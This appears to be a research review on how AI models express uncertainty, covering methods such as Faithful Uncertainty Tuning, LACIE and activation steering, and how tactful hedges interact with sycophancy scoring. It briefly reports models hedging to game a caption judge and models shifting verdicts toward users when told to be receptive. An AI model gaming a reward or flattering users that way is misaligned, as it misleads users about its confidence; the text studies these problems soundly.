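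How much a hedge hurts a response also depends on the task. To someone who asked for the capital of Mauritania, "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" is clearly less useful than "Nouakchott". A judge looking for invented objects in an image description may see little harm in "there appears to be a bench", and may be lenient if there is no bench. This could plausibly explain the conflicting results, but the studies also differed in their raters, models and hedges. "I'm not sure" admits ignorance, whereas "appears to be" sounds like careful observation. To find out which difference matters, a researcher could have the same people and models rate responses to both kinds of task, with both kinds of hedge in each.

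Some researchers treat hedging as a way to cheat. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a model learns to write image captions from a judge that lists their errors, and it could avoid errors by writing "possibly" or "A or B". The judge therefore counts a hedge as an error when the image settles the matter, which raises the cost of hedging a true claim. The researchers also multiply the reward by a penalty:

penalty = e^(−*c* × number of vague phrases above a free allowance)

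If *c* were 0.1, five phrases above the allowance would reduce the reward by 39%. Longer captions have a larger allowance, but the penalty for exceeding it applies to justified doubt as well as to evasion.

Other researchers ask the judge to reward justified doubt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) instructs it to check whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness, and lists "I guess" and "probably" as signs of uncertainty. This rule is sensible for facts, but when the answer is feedback, the judge could mistake tact for doubt and mark down an accurate criticism.

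Training can also encourage hedging by accident. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a reward model on a control dataset whose preferred answers happened to be longer and more hedged. The correlation between the reward model's preferences and the difference in hedges rose from 0.07 to 0.26. Length may explain some of this increase.

Tact may also affect ratings. Someone who asks for an opinion on their own poem may prefer the gentler reply, even if they dislike "perhaps" in an answer about a date. Raters would then reward social hedges and penalise epistemic ones, and a count that combined the two could show almost no bias. This might be one reason the bias in Zhou and colleagues' datasets was so small. Labelling the hedges in preference data by function would test this explanation.

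### What developers ask for

Developers also publish general rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". A 2025 version has separate rules headed "Express uncertainty" and "Don't be sycophantic", as listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The rule on uncertainty is a guideline, the type of rule that is easiest to override. OpenAI's own summary also mentions clarifying "uncertain details" separately from giving "critical feedback when appropriate".

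The rule on uncertainty in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Fein and colleagues used the same order, without the option of not answering, and the reward models they tested mostly failed to follow it. Those models came from other organisations, so the failure isn't direct evidence about OpenAI's training, but it shows that a written rule doesn't guarantee that a reward model will favour the same answers.

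In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for calibrated uncertainty and warns against needless caveats. It also allows Claude to phrase things diplomatically, as long as doing so is not dishonest.

Both documents therefore treat honesty about doubt and honesty in feedback as separate matters, much like the distinction between epistemic and social hedges. But sycophancy and dishonest diplomacy mostly concern what a model tells the user, while a social hedge can soften the wording of an accurate criticism. Neither document appears to give a rule for a "perhaps" that the user could read as either doubt or tact.

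Claude's constitution asks it not to convey less confidence than it has. Read strictly, that rules out "Perhaps the second paragraph could be shorter" when Claude is sure that the paragraph is too long. It would still allow "I'm afraid the second paragraph is too long", which is tactful without sounding unsure.

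## Training hedges to report uncertainty

A model can follow a rule against understating its confidence only if its wording depends on its confidence. Ordinary preference training does not reliably create this link, so researchers have tried other methods, from better prompts to changes in the model's internal activations.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes two early attempts from 2022. Sabrina Mielke and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a chatbot's answer was correct, then used the prediction to choose a control token, a code that steers the chatbot towards more or less confident wording. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow its answers to arithmetic problems with a statement such as "high confidence".

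Both attempts aimed at calibration, as do some later methods, while others aim at faithfulness. Suppose a model gives the same wrong date for a bridge every time it is asked. Training for calibration should teach it to hedge the date, provided something in the model marks the date as doubtful, whereas training for faithfulness should teach it to state the date plainly.

### From ten answers to one hedge

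Eikema and colleagues' own method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, fine-tunes a model on its own answers after adding hedges that match its confidence. For a question about when a bridge opened, it works like this:

1. The model answers the question ten times. Six answers say 1932, two say 1934, one says 1930 and one says 1928.
2. The researchers take one answer, "The bridge opened in 1932", and count how many of the ten agree with it. Six out of ten gives a confidence of 0.6.
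3. They look up 0.6 in a table based on research into how people interpret such phrases. Confidence between 0.55 and 0.70 corresponds to "likely".
4. Another model works the hedge into the sentence: "The bridge likely opened in 1932."
5. After doing the same for the other nine answers and for thousands more questions, the researchers fine-tune the model on the rewritten sentences.

In practice, the method compares each answer only with the other nine, so that it doesn't count as agreeing with itself. The confidence in 1932 is then 5 ÷ 9, or 0.56, which is still just enough for "likely". Once trained, the model writes the hedge in a single answer, so a user doesn't have to wait for ten. A version that needs less computation leaves the sentence unchanged and adds "It is likely" after it.

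The less common answers also get hedges. An answer of 1934 agrees with one of the other nine, so it gets "almost impossible", and 1930 agrees with none, so it gets "impossible". The model therefore learns to write sentences like "It is impossible that the bridge opened in 1930." This is meant to express uncertainty, but a reader will take it as a denial from someone who knows the real date. After training, 54% of OLMo 2 13B's answers to obscure questions contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". These sentences still score well for faithfulness, because very weak wording matches very low confidence.

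These are the scores (cMFG) on PopQA, the set of obscure questions that also supplied the training data:

| Version | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original model, asked to express uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned, hedge added after the sentence | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned, hedge worked into the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

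Fine-tuning clearly beat a simple request. But a model that wrote "probably" in every answer would score 0.71, so the scores alone are weak evidence that the hedges track confidence. The sentences themselves are better evidence. OLMo 2 13B wrote that Woody Allen "very likely" directed *Anything Else*, and most of its sampled answers named Allen. It called its answer for *Two of Us* "unlikely", and its samples for that film named several people.

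The method needs no correct answers for training, and Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot stop a model from being confidently wrong. When OLMo 2 13B worked the hedge into the sentence, its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points on three sets of questions. The model also hedged too much when it was confident. Compared with the original model, it lost the most faithfulness on questions where its repeated answers mostly agreed.

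### Asking for faithful hedges

Prompting requires no training. Liu and colleagues, who had tested 16 models and found that simple requests achieve little, developed a procedure called MetaFaith to produce better instructions. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write prompts based on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Some of these prompts tell the model to reflect on its confidence before answering. Others describe the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty. The most effective kind combined this description with examples of hedges.

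To find out whether the description mattered, the researchers also tested prompts that contained only the hedging advice. These are the scores on PopQA:

| Model | Simple request | Hedging advice only | Advice and metacognitive description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 to 0.67 | 0.72 to 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68 to 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 to 0.64 |
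| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68 to 0.69 | 0.72 to 0.74 |

The metacognitive description helped every model, but the hedging advice alone produced between half and three-quarters of the improvement. Liu and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the description is crucial. In a separate comparison, people preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from a simple request 83% of the time.

### Training on a reader's reaction

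A hedge that matches the model's confidence still fails if readers misunderstand it, so two groups trained models on what a simulated reader concludes from their answers.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, had a speaker model write ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model, the listener, read each response with the answer blanked out, so that it had to judge by the wording, and gave a probability of accepting it. The researchers treated any probability above the median, 0.66, as acceptance. They then ranked the responses to each question:

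right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted

About 14,000 pairs of better and worse responses became the data for direct preference optimization.

Five people accepted or rejected answers from a "teammate" in a trivia game, to test whether the training helped human listeners as well as the simulated one. On questions they didn't already know the answer to, they accepted 32 wrong answers from the original Mistral 7B and 17 from the trained version, a fall of 47%. They accepted almost the same number of right answers from each (31 and 30).

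Hedging may not explain all of this. In a larger automatic test, the trained model declined to answer 25% of questions, up from 0.8%, and no player would accept "I don't know" as an answer. None of the training responses was a refusal, but the ranking may still have encouraged caution, because it gives as much credit for a wrong answer the listener rejects as for a right answer the listener accepts.

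LACIE treats each response as having one answer, but a paragraph can make a dozen claims that deserve different degrees of doubt. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B in two stages to express these differences. In the first, Llama wrote many paragraphs on each topic, and a stronger model summarised them, stating more confidence in claims that appeared more often. A date in six of ten paragraphs might become "I estimate a 60% chance that the bridge opened in 1932." Fine-tuning on the summaries taught Llama to include statements like this.

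In the second stage, a simulated reader used each new paragraph to answer a related question, dividing its probability among the possible answers. Llama's reward depended on how much probability the correct answer received:

reward = ln(probability the reader gives to the correct answer)

This reward is highest on average when the model's wording conveys how likely it is to be right. Suppose there are only two possible dates, and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. Wording that leads the reader to give the model's answer a 60% chance earns −0.67 on average. Wording that suggests even odds earns −0.69, and wording that suggests a 90% chance earns −0.98 because confident errors are penalised heavily.

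Readers of the trained model's paragraphs made better-calibrated predictions than readers of paragraphs from a version trained only for factual accuracy, and their predictions were at least as accurate. The result held for human readers on trivia questions. However, the model often stated its confidence as a percentage, which is much harder to misread than "perhaps". Band and colleagues leave open how closely people and models agree on what vaguer phrases mean.

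### Settling the number before the words

Other researchers first train a model to give a number that faithfully reflects its confidence, and leave the wording of hedges until later. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to put a confidence score after each sentence. During training, the model writes several answers to the same question, which are used both to train it and to estimate its confidence. It is rewarded when its scores match that estimate, and also for accuracy, calibration and following the format.

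The metacognitive feedback comes from a further question. The model predicts how well its scores match its confidence, and the researchers compare this prediction with the actual share of sentences that match:

*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

Answers with above-average faithfulness have the faithfulness part of their learning signal multiplied by 1 + *Z*. If three of an answer's four scores match, the actual share is 0.75. A model that predicts 0.75 gets a multiplier of 2, and one that predicts 0.25 gets 1.75. Faithful answers therefore count for more when the model also predicts this share accurately.

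In the second stage, another model rewrites the answer in words. It receives a set of suitable hedges for each score, together with any details about the style or audience. These are average results over ten datasets, using a revised version of cMFG:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Qwen3 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
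| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without the multiplier | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with the multiplier | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| The same, rewritten with hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The rewriting barely reduced faithfulness. The paper reports gains of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, but the 63% figure is for Qwen3 8B, for which ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly worse than no training. The gain for Llama 3.1 8B was 9%.

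Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, also choose the words last, but they correct the confidence number first. If six of ten answers give 1932 as the year the bridge opened, they represent the confidence as a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.6. Then they check how often answers with that confidence were right on questions with known answers. If only 40% were right, they lower the mean to about 0.4.

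To turn the corrected curve into words, they search a list of hedges. Each hedge has its own curve, which shows how much confidence a panel of three language models perceived in sentences containing it. Another model then rewrites the answer, using the five hedges with the closest curves as a guide. It might write that the bridge "possibly" opened in 1932, where Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would use "likely".

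Yeh and colleagues call their main measure "faithfulness divergence", but it measures how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was right, so it is closer to a test of calibration than of agreement with the model's own confidence. When confidence was estimated from repeated answers, rewriting reduced the measure by 22% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and by 66% on two other datasets. The same panel of models rated the hedges for the list and judged the rewritten answers, which probably inflates the improvement, and people might interpret the hedges differently.

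### Adding doubt inside the model

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, changed a model's activations while it was writing. They averaged the activations for questions the model answered with a lot of expressed doubt, then subtracted the average for questions it answered with little. Adding the resulting direction to the activations makes the model sound less sure, and subtracting it makes the model sound surer.

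To reduce confident errors, they added the direction in proportion to the missing doubt:

strength = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty, with a minimum of 0

Semantic uncertainty measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, and verbal uncertainty measures how much doubt the wording expresses, as scored by a judge model. When semantic uncertainty is 0.7 and verbal uncertainty is 0.2, the strength is 0.5.

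In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers that were wrong and confidently worded fell from 32.4% to 22.3%, averaged over three sets of short factual questions. Only about a third of that fall came from wrong answers that gained a hedge. The rest came from refusals, which rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. In Qwen2.5 7B, added hedges accounted for nearly two-thirds of the fall.

Some of the effect of adding the doubt direction may come simply from disturbing the model. On PopQA, adding a random direction cut Llama's confident errors from 33.7% to 28.8%, while the doubt direction cut them to 21.6%.

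### Why equal hedging can look calibrated

A training method can lower a model's calibration error by making it hedge everything to the same degree. The trained model would then be like the model with a confidence of 0.6 in every answer, which was perfectly calibrated but no help in spotting errors. Band and colleagues recognise this problem and use a training reward that penalises uniform hedging.

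Suppose a model gets easy questions right 90% of the time and hard ones 50% of the time, with equal numbers of each and two possible answers to every question. Saying "70%" every time earns −0.61 on average. Saying "90%" for the easy questions and "50%" for the hard ones is equally well calibrated but earns a higher average, −0.51.

Band and colleagues also plotted stated confidence against accuracy. A model that always said "70%" would appear as a single point, while their trained model's confidence covered a wide range and stayed close to its accuracy throughout.

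The same plot can be used to check faithfulness by replacing accuracy with the model's own confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues report that their trained models' scores followed confidence at every level, which is stronger evidence of faithfulness than an average of 0.84.

### New tasks and open conversation

The improvements often carry over to new kinds of question. Liu and colleagues' models, trained by reinforcement learning on PopQA alone, scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on each of the ten datasets, which included mathematics and common-sense reasoning. When the models were trained on one of three other datasets instead, they averaged 0.80 or 0.81. Ji and colleagues found that a direction taken from one set of trivia questions worked almost as well on two others.

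Transfer was less clear for Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. Eikema and colleagues' 13B model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two sets of questions it had not trained on, almost the same as on PopQA. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, who tried the method on other models, say it mostly helps on tasks similar to the training task. Their figures do not fit this well, because the fine-tuned Qwen3 8B scored only 0.57 on PopQA, which it had trained on, and 0.74 on a test of spotting made-up facts. The method may have been a poor fit for that model.

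A model can also improve on a new task partly by giving less information. Band and colleagues' model wrote more accurate biographies than one trained for factual accuracy, although it had not been trained on biographies. Band and colleagues attribute part of the gain to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. LACIE roughly doubled Mistral 7B's truthfulness on a set of common misconceptions, from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

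Yeh and colleagues' correction sometimes worked better on exam questions when they had fitted it to a different dataset. They explain that a dataset with more overconfident answers teaches a stronger correction, which helps on other datasets where the model is also overconfident. Much of the benefit could therefore come from lowering confidence in general, which would not help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

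Average scores also don't show whether a particular hedge keeps its meaning. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* found that the confidence behind a word such as "likely" shifted from task to task in models without this kind of training. In the larger models, though, hedges tended to cluster at several broad levels of confidence, so training may be able to build on those existing levels. Measuring each hedge separately before and after training would show whether the confidence behind it had become more stable.

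These training methods remain largely untested in open conversation. Eikema and colleagues say they do not know how their method would perform in dialogue or longer texts, and Ji and colleagues studied only short answers. Even the broader tests mostly used questions with known answers, and they did not include users who object to an answer, ask for an opinion or share a poem.

Confidence estimates may also be unreliable in those settings. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning counts only contradictions as signs of uncertainty, so if a model criticised a paragraph in one review and did not mention it in the others, the method would train the model to call the criticism "certain".

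### What happens to a tactful "perhaps"

Suppose a model has 0.95 confidence that the second paragraph of an essay is too long and tells the writer, "Perhaps the second paragraph could be shorter." None of these studies tested a sentence like this, so the effects below are inferences from how each method works.

| Method | Likely effect on "perhaps" |
|---|---|
| Prompting for faithful hedges | The model probably drops it, and the judge counts it as doubt if it stays |
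| Fine-tuning on rewritten answers | The rewriting step replaces it with "certain" |
| Simulated listener (LACIE) | Training penalises it if it makes the listener reject a correct criticism |
| Simulated reader of paragraphs | Training penalises it if it lowers the reader's probability for a correct claim |
| Numerical scores, then rewriting | The score ignores it, and the rewriting step probably replaces it with a stronger phrase |
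| Retrieved hedges | The rewriting step replaces it if the confidence comes from repeated answers, and the panel counts it as doubt if the confidence comes from the wording |
| Added activation | It stays, because the method never removes doubt |

The less compute-intensive version of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning adds a phrase to the original sentence without changing it, so it would produce the especially odd "Perhaps the second paragraph could be shorter. It is certain."

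With a simulated reader, the penalty for a polite hedge depends on how the reader interprets "perhaps". If the word lowers the reader's probability from 0.95 to 0.60, the reward for a true claim falls from −0.05 to −0.51. A reader that recognised the hedge as tact would keep its probability near 0.95, so the reward would barely change. But the simulated readers in these studies learned from factual questions, which gave them little training in recognising tact.

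The only direct sign that such training can affect politeness comes from LACIE. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained model answered correctly with 100% confidence and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that users may find this tone rude or off-putting, and they leave training for calibration and politeness together to future work. They did not measure how often the model used this tone.

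The judges used to score faithfulness probably share the readers' blind spot. To choose a judge for MetaFaith, Liu and colleagues added hedges such as "I think" to 300 factual answers and picked the judge whose scores best matched people's ratings of how decisive each hedge sounds. The test is sensible for factual answers, but it favours a judge that scores a hedge as equally decisive wherever it appears.

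Ji and colleagues' method keeps the "perhaps" only because its formula replaces negative differences with 0. If semantic uncertainty is 0.05 and verbal uncertainty is 0.50, the difference is −0.45, so the method makes no change. Without that rule, it would subtract the doubt direction and probably remove the word.

Rewriting at the end allows more tact, since the instructions can describe the audience. In Liu, Caciularu and colleagues' evaluation, people judged the rewritten hedges better suited to the context than those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in 96% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of tact, however, because the alternative hedges were stock phrases such as "It is very likely that".

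The faithfulness score would rise from 0.55 to about 0.95 if the model dropped the tactful "perhaps" and wrote "It is certain that the second paragraph is too long" instead.

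## Training and checking tact separately

Few people would criticise a friend's essay in those words. The main reason to let a model keep some of its tact is that accurate feedback can fail if the other person stops listening. Some of the most direct evidence for this comes from teenagers teaching one another algebra.

### Hedging between pupils

Madaio, Cassell and Ogan (2017), in *I think you just got mixed up*, studied 12 pairs of pupils aged 12 to 15 who took turns tutoring each other over five weekly sessions. Half the pairs were friends and half were strangers. Observers rated each pair's rapport from short video clips, and the pupils reported how well they thought they could teach. If tutors hedged because they felt unsure, the least confident should have hedged most. If they hedged to spare their partner embarrassment, the confident ones might have hedged more, because they would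 worry less about sounding unsure.

The results somewhat favoured politeness as the explanation for the tutors' hedges. Confident tutors hedged about 3% of their instructions when rapport was low and 1% when it was high. Less confident tutors with low rapport also hedged about 1%, though the difference between them and confident tutors with low rapport was not quite significant (p = .07). These tutors were rated on confidence in their teaching, so even a confident tutor could have been unsure of the next step in a problem. But every tutor had written instructions for solving similar problems, which probably limited their doubts about the algebra.

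In pairs who were not close, pupils solved more problems when their tutors hedged instructions, and learned more when their tutors hedged remarks about how well they had understood. Hedging had no effect in close pairs. The evidence for this benefit is thin, though later work on tutoring software often cites it. The reported p-value for problems solved is .048, but the reported t value (1.98) and degrees of freedom (22) give about .06. Nobody told the tutors when to hedge, so those who hedged may simply have been more patient. Madaio and colleagues also cite a warning from earlier research that pupils may come to distrust a tutor who keeps hedging in a subject like algebra, where problems have definite answers.

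Most of the hedges were qualifiers such as "just" and "actually", which appeared in about 5% of everything the pupils said, compared with 2% for phrases expressing doubt, such as "I think" and "I guess". For example, "You just add 5 to both sides" makes the step sound easy without suggesting that it might be wrong. So even if hedging did help, the study gives little reason to think that a tutor needs to use words of doubt such as "perhaps".

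### Building a tutor that hedges

Abulimiti and colleagues used recordings from the same project to build a hedge generator. They fine-tuned three small language models on the conversations, then checked whether the models hedged in the same places as the real tutors. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.54 on a test with equal numbers of hedged and unhedged turns, where guessing would give about 0.5.

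The researchers then had each model write 50 candidates for every turn. A classifier went through them, starting with the most probable, and picked the first that matched the real tutor's choice to hedge or not. This raised the scores of the two best models to 0.84 and 0.85. Most of the remaining errors were missing hedges, usually because the classifier found no suitable hedge among the 50.

This method produces a hedge on request but does not determine when to use one. In *When to generate hedges in peer-tutoring interactions*, Abulimiti, Clavel and Cassell (2023) tried to predict when hedges would occur from the pupils' words, rapport and gaze over the previous four turns. The best model had an F1 of 0.28, against 0.11 for guesses based on how common hedges were. It found about half the hedged turns, but four in five of its predictions of a hedge were wrong. As in the earlier study, higher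 rapport went with fewer hedges.

Neither system measured how sure the tutor was of a particular step. A tutor built this way could tell a nervous pupil "I think you divide by three" when the answer key gives three, and the pupil could not tell that the "I think" was only politeness.

### Engaging with a view without adopting it

A model can also be considerate by showing that it has understood what the user thinks. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) argues that common tests for sycophancy don't distinguish this from giving in. In the paper's example, a user likes a poem that the model considers bad. The model could say that it understands the appeal, then add either that it sees important flaws or that it finds the poem excellent. It engages with the user's opinion in both replies but abandons its own only in the second.

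To see whether existing tests make this distinction, the researchers collected Reddit disputes in which the poster was in the wrong, according to the top comment. They scored replies on four signs of "social sycophancy": validating the poster, giving advice indirectly, accepting the poster's framing, and being positive. Replies with more of these signs were more receptive, with a correlation of 0.64.

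GPT-5.6 Terra then rewrote the human comments using a recipe called H.E.A.R.: hedge, emphasise agreement, acknowledge the other view, and reframe positively. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher for sycophancy. Some increase was inevitable, because the recipe includes acknowledgement and positive wording, which both count towards the sycophancy score. Isley and colleagues object to this overlap.

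In an experiment with 200 participants, rewriting human comments from Reddit to be more receptive raised their quality ratings by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale. Rewriting model replies raised their ratings by 0.13 points. The original model replies were already much more receptive than the Reddit comments, which left less to improve. Participants who thought the poster was in the wrong still preferred the receptive version of the human comments. The rewriting changed several features at once, so the experiment cannot show whether the hedges helped. Participants also did not rate how sure each adviser sounded.

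The researchers measured deference separately. They gave each model the same dispute twice, once in the poster's own words and once as a story about "Person A". A pair of replies scored 1 if the model blamed the poster less when talking to the poster, 0 if it blamed the poster more, and 0.5 if the blame was the same. An average of 0.5 therefore means that the model did not favour the user overall. They then tried two ways of making the models more receptive:

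| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Model told to answer receptively | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Model answers first, then rewrites its answer receptively | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Telling the models to be receptive shifted their verdicts towards the user, even though the instructions said the recipe was not meant for conceding. Having them answer first largely prevented this, and their replies were still much more receptive.

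### Points for hedging when certain

Tact can leave a verdict unchanged and still make it sound less certain. The study's receptiveness score does not guard against this. A judge model rates ten features of a reply from 0 to 4, and each rating is multiplied by a weight. The researchers derived the weights from people's ratings of 2,860 texts. These are the five features that raise the score:

| Feature | Weight |
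|---|---|
| Inviting the other person to say more | 0.179 |
| Acknowledging their perspective | 0.130 |
| Emphasising agreement | 0.117 |
| Hedging | 0.107 |
| Reframing positively | 0.042 |

The judge's instructions list "I'm not fully sure" as an example of hedging and never mention the writer's actual confidence. Suppose a model concludes in all 20 of its answers that a user was wrong to read a partner's messages. If it adds enough hedges to raise its hedging rating from 0 to 2, its score rises by 2 × 0.107, or about 0.21. The score would rise by the same amount if the model had reached that conclusion in only 11 of the 20 answers. A developer who used this score as a training reward would encourage the model to hedge regardless of its confidence.

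The check on verdicts would not catch the problem, because it treats a softened "You're in the wrong" as equivalent to a firm one, and the judge is instructed not to penalise hedges. One example in the rewriting instructions turns a plain statement that Pride is wonderful into "I think Pride is often wonderful". This changes the claim by adding "often", as well as weakening the commitment to it with "I think".

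The score can still be a good measure of receptiveness, since people tend to find hedged statements more receptive. The recipe also deliberately separates hedging from doubt. A summary from Harvard's Shorenstein Center tells speakers to hedge "even when you feel very certain about your beliefs". Julia Minson (2026), who helped develop the recipe and co-wrote the study, defends this advice in a book excerpt, *Ways to keep talking — and maybe find way forward — amid riven times*. She argues that the purpose is to show engagement with the other person's view, and that most disputed issues are complex enough to justify a hedge. Her defense is reasonable for two people arguing about immigration, who already know where the other stands, but it is less convincing for a chatbot, whose wording may be the user's only evidence of how sure it is.

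A developer could remove hedging from the score, recalculate the other weights and probably still reward most of what people recognise as receptive. Raising the rating for acknowledgement from 0 to 2 adds 0.26 to the score, and doing the same for inviting the other person to say more adds 0.36. Both count for more than hedging. With all five features at their maximum, hedging contributes 0.43 of 2.30 points, or less than a fifth.

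### Rewriting a hedged criticism

Suppose a user has written an essay about a flood and explains that readers need to know the town first. The model is 0.95 confident that the second paragraph is too long. Instead of "Perhaps the second paragraph could be shorter", it could write:

> I can see you want readers to know the town before the flood arrives. I'm afraid the second paragraph is too long, though, and I'm confident about that. It describes the market square twice. Which description would you rather keep?

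If its confidence were only 0.55, it could lower the stated certainty without changing the tone by rewriting just the second sentence as "I'm afraid the second paragraph may be too long, though I'm not at all sure."

"I'm afraid" is a dispreferred marker, a kind of phrase that did not seem to make a diagnosis sound doubtful in the experiment with doctors' letters. The opening sentence acknowledges the user's aim. Minson stresses that a bare "I hear you" is not enough and that speakers should restate the other person's concern in their own words. Isley and colleagues add a useful safeguard by instructing the model to restate only views that the user has expressed and not to present its own opinions as points of agreement.

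The sentence about the market square gives a reason that the user can check. Minson advises against words like "because" and "therefore" in disagreements, since they can sound condescending, and guidance from Northwestern University gives the same warning. This advice concerns the connecting words, so a criticism can still give reasons. The rewritten criticism puts its reason in a separate sentence, without "because".

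The closing question leaves the choice of what to cut to the user. Asking "Do you think the second paragraph might be too long?" would be a mistake because it hides the model's judgement. The rubric gives high weight to inviting the other person to say more, but it rewards questions about their thinking, so it only indirectly supports asking which description to keep.

This rewriting takes 41 words instead of seven. A model with twenty comments on an essay should acknowledge the writer's aim once, at the start, and need not state its confidence each time, since a plain statement already implies it. Nobody has tested whether users find the rewriting as kind as the original "perhaps".

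### Training tone after the judgement

A developer could train a model to write this way by combining two of the methods above, drafting the answer first and choosing among many candidates:

1. The model drafts its judgement plainly, with wording that matches its confidence.
2. It writes several more considerate versions, following instructions that do not mention hedging.
3. A judge discards any version that changes the claim or its stated certainty.
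4. People choose the most considerate of the remaining versions, which become the preferred answers in preference training.

The raters could then reward kindness without rewarding lower certainty, because every version they saw would express about the same certainty. The limit in the third step can't be very strict. Even the small model trained to rate hedged sentences was typically off by about 0.07, so discarding versions that differed by more than 0.05 would remove many good ones. A limit of 0.10 would be more practical, though it would let small changes in certainty through.

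This is a proposal. Isley and colleagues had models rewrite their answers at the time of use and did not train them to do so.

### Human norms or a strict rule

Some researchers would not want a model to separate the two functions completely. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should follow human norms for expressing uncertainty, because people will treat a conversational system somewhat like a person and interpret its hedges as they would a person's. They do not want chatbots to seem more human. They also cite research in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged was more resilient.

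Human norms let people hedge out of either doubt or tact. But Ulmer and colleagues also want a model to use similar expressions for similarly likely events in every conversation, as individual people usually do. A model would break that rule if it used "possibly" to mean 50% with a colleague and 90% with a boss. People who would reserve epistemic markers for real doubt share this aim, but they and Ulmer and colleagues still disagree about whether a model may also use those markers to be polite.

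The strict rule has a clear advantage in high-stakes advice. A model that is sure a user with chest pain needs help should say "Please get medical help now". The rule should still allow "You could see a doctor if it lasts" for a mild cough, because "could" expresses no doubt there. It therefore has to apply to a word's function rather than ban a list of words.

Criticism is harder because much of it is opinion. In the experiment on Reddit disputes, when both the top comment and the model had blamed the poster, participants still judged that the poster was not in the wrong 27% of the time. A model can give the same verdict every time on a question that divides reasonable people. People often say "I think" in such cases, and banning the phrase would make opinions sound like facts. But users can't tell from "I think" whether the model is unsure, being polite or giving an opinion. The model could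 instead say "My view is firm, but many people would disagree," which is longer but more informative.

Cultures with different politeness norms are the hardest case for both positions. A model that applied English standards in Japanese could sound rude, and readers used to frequent hedges might read too much certainty into its plain statements. But following local norms also has a drawback, because bilingual people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English.

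The strict rule works better across languages if it applies to the certainty readers perceive. A Japanese answer could then contain more hedges than its English equivalent, as long as Japanese readers perceived the same certainty. This requires ratings from native readers. Ulmer and colleagues described such resources as "practically non-existent" outside English in 2025, and the later study of seven languages filled only a small part of the gap. Its Japanese readers disagreed about double hedges, so no single conversion table could match every reader's interpretation.

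Ulmer and colleagues also want models to adapt to each user's knowledge and tolerance for risk. The strict rule allows this, because a model could give a cautious user more warnings, or explain more to a beginner, without claiming to be less sure than it is.

### A combined check after training

After training, an auditor needs to test two requirements. A change of audience may alter the tone but not the stated certainty, and a change in the model's confidence must alter the stated certainty whoever is listening. The questions about bridges from the 2×2 audit would do for a start, with readers rating how certain each answer sounds instead of coders counting hedges. These invented averages show the calculation:

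| Stated certainty | Neutral user | Author of the book | Change with audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known dates (confidence 0.95) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Unknown dates (confidence 0.45) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Response to confidence | 0.90 | 0.50 | |

The audience score is the average size of the change between users, here (0.25 + 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.15. A perfect score is 0. The auditor should calculate the change for each question and ignore its direction, so that rises and falls do not cancel out. Random variation will also produce some change, which the auditor can estimate by comparing two sets of answers to the same neutral user.

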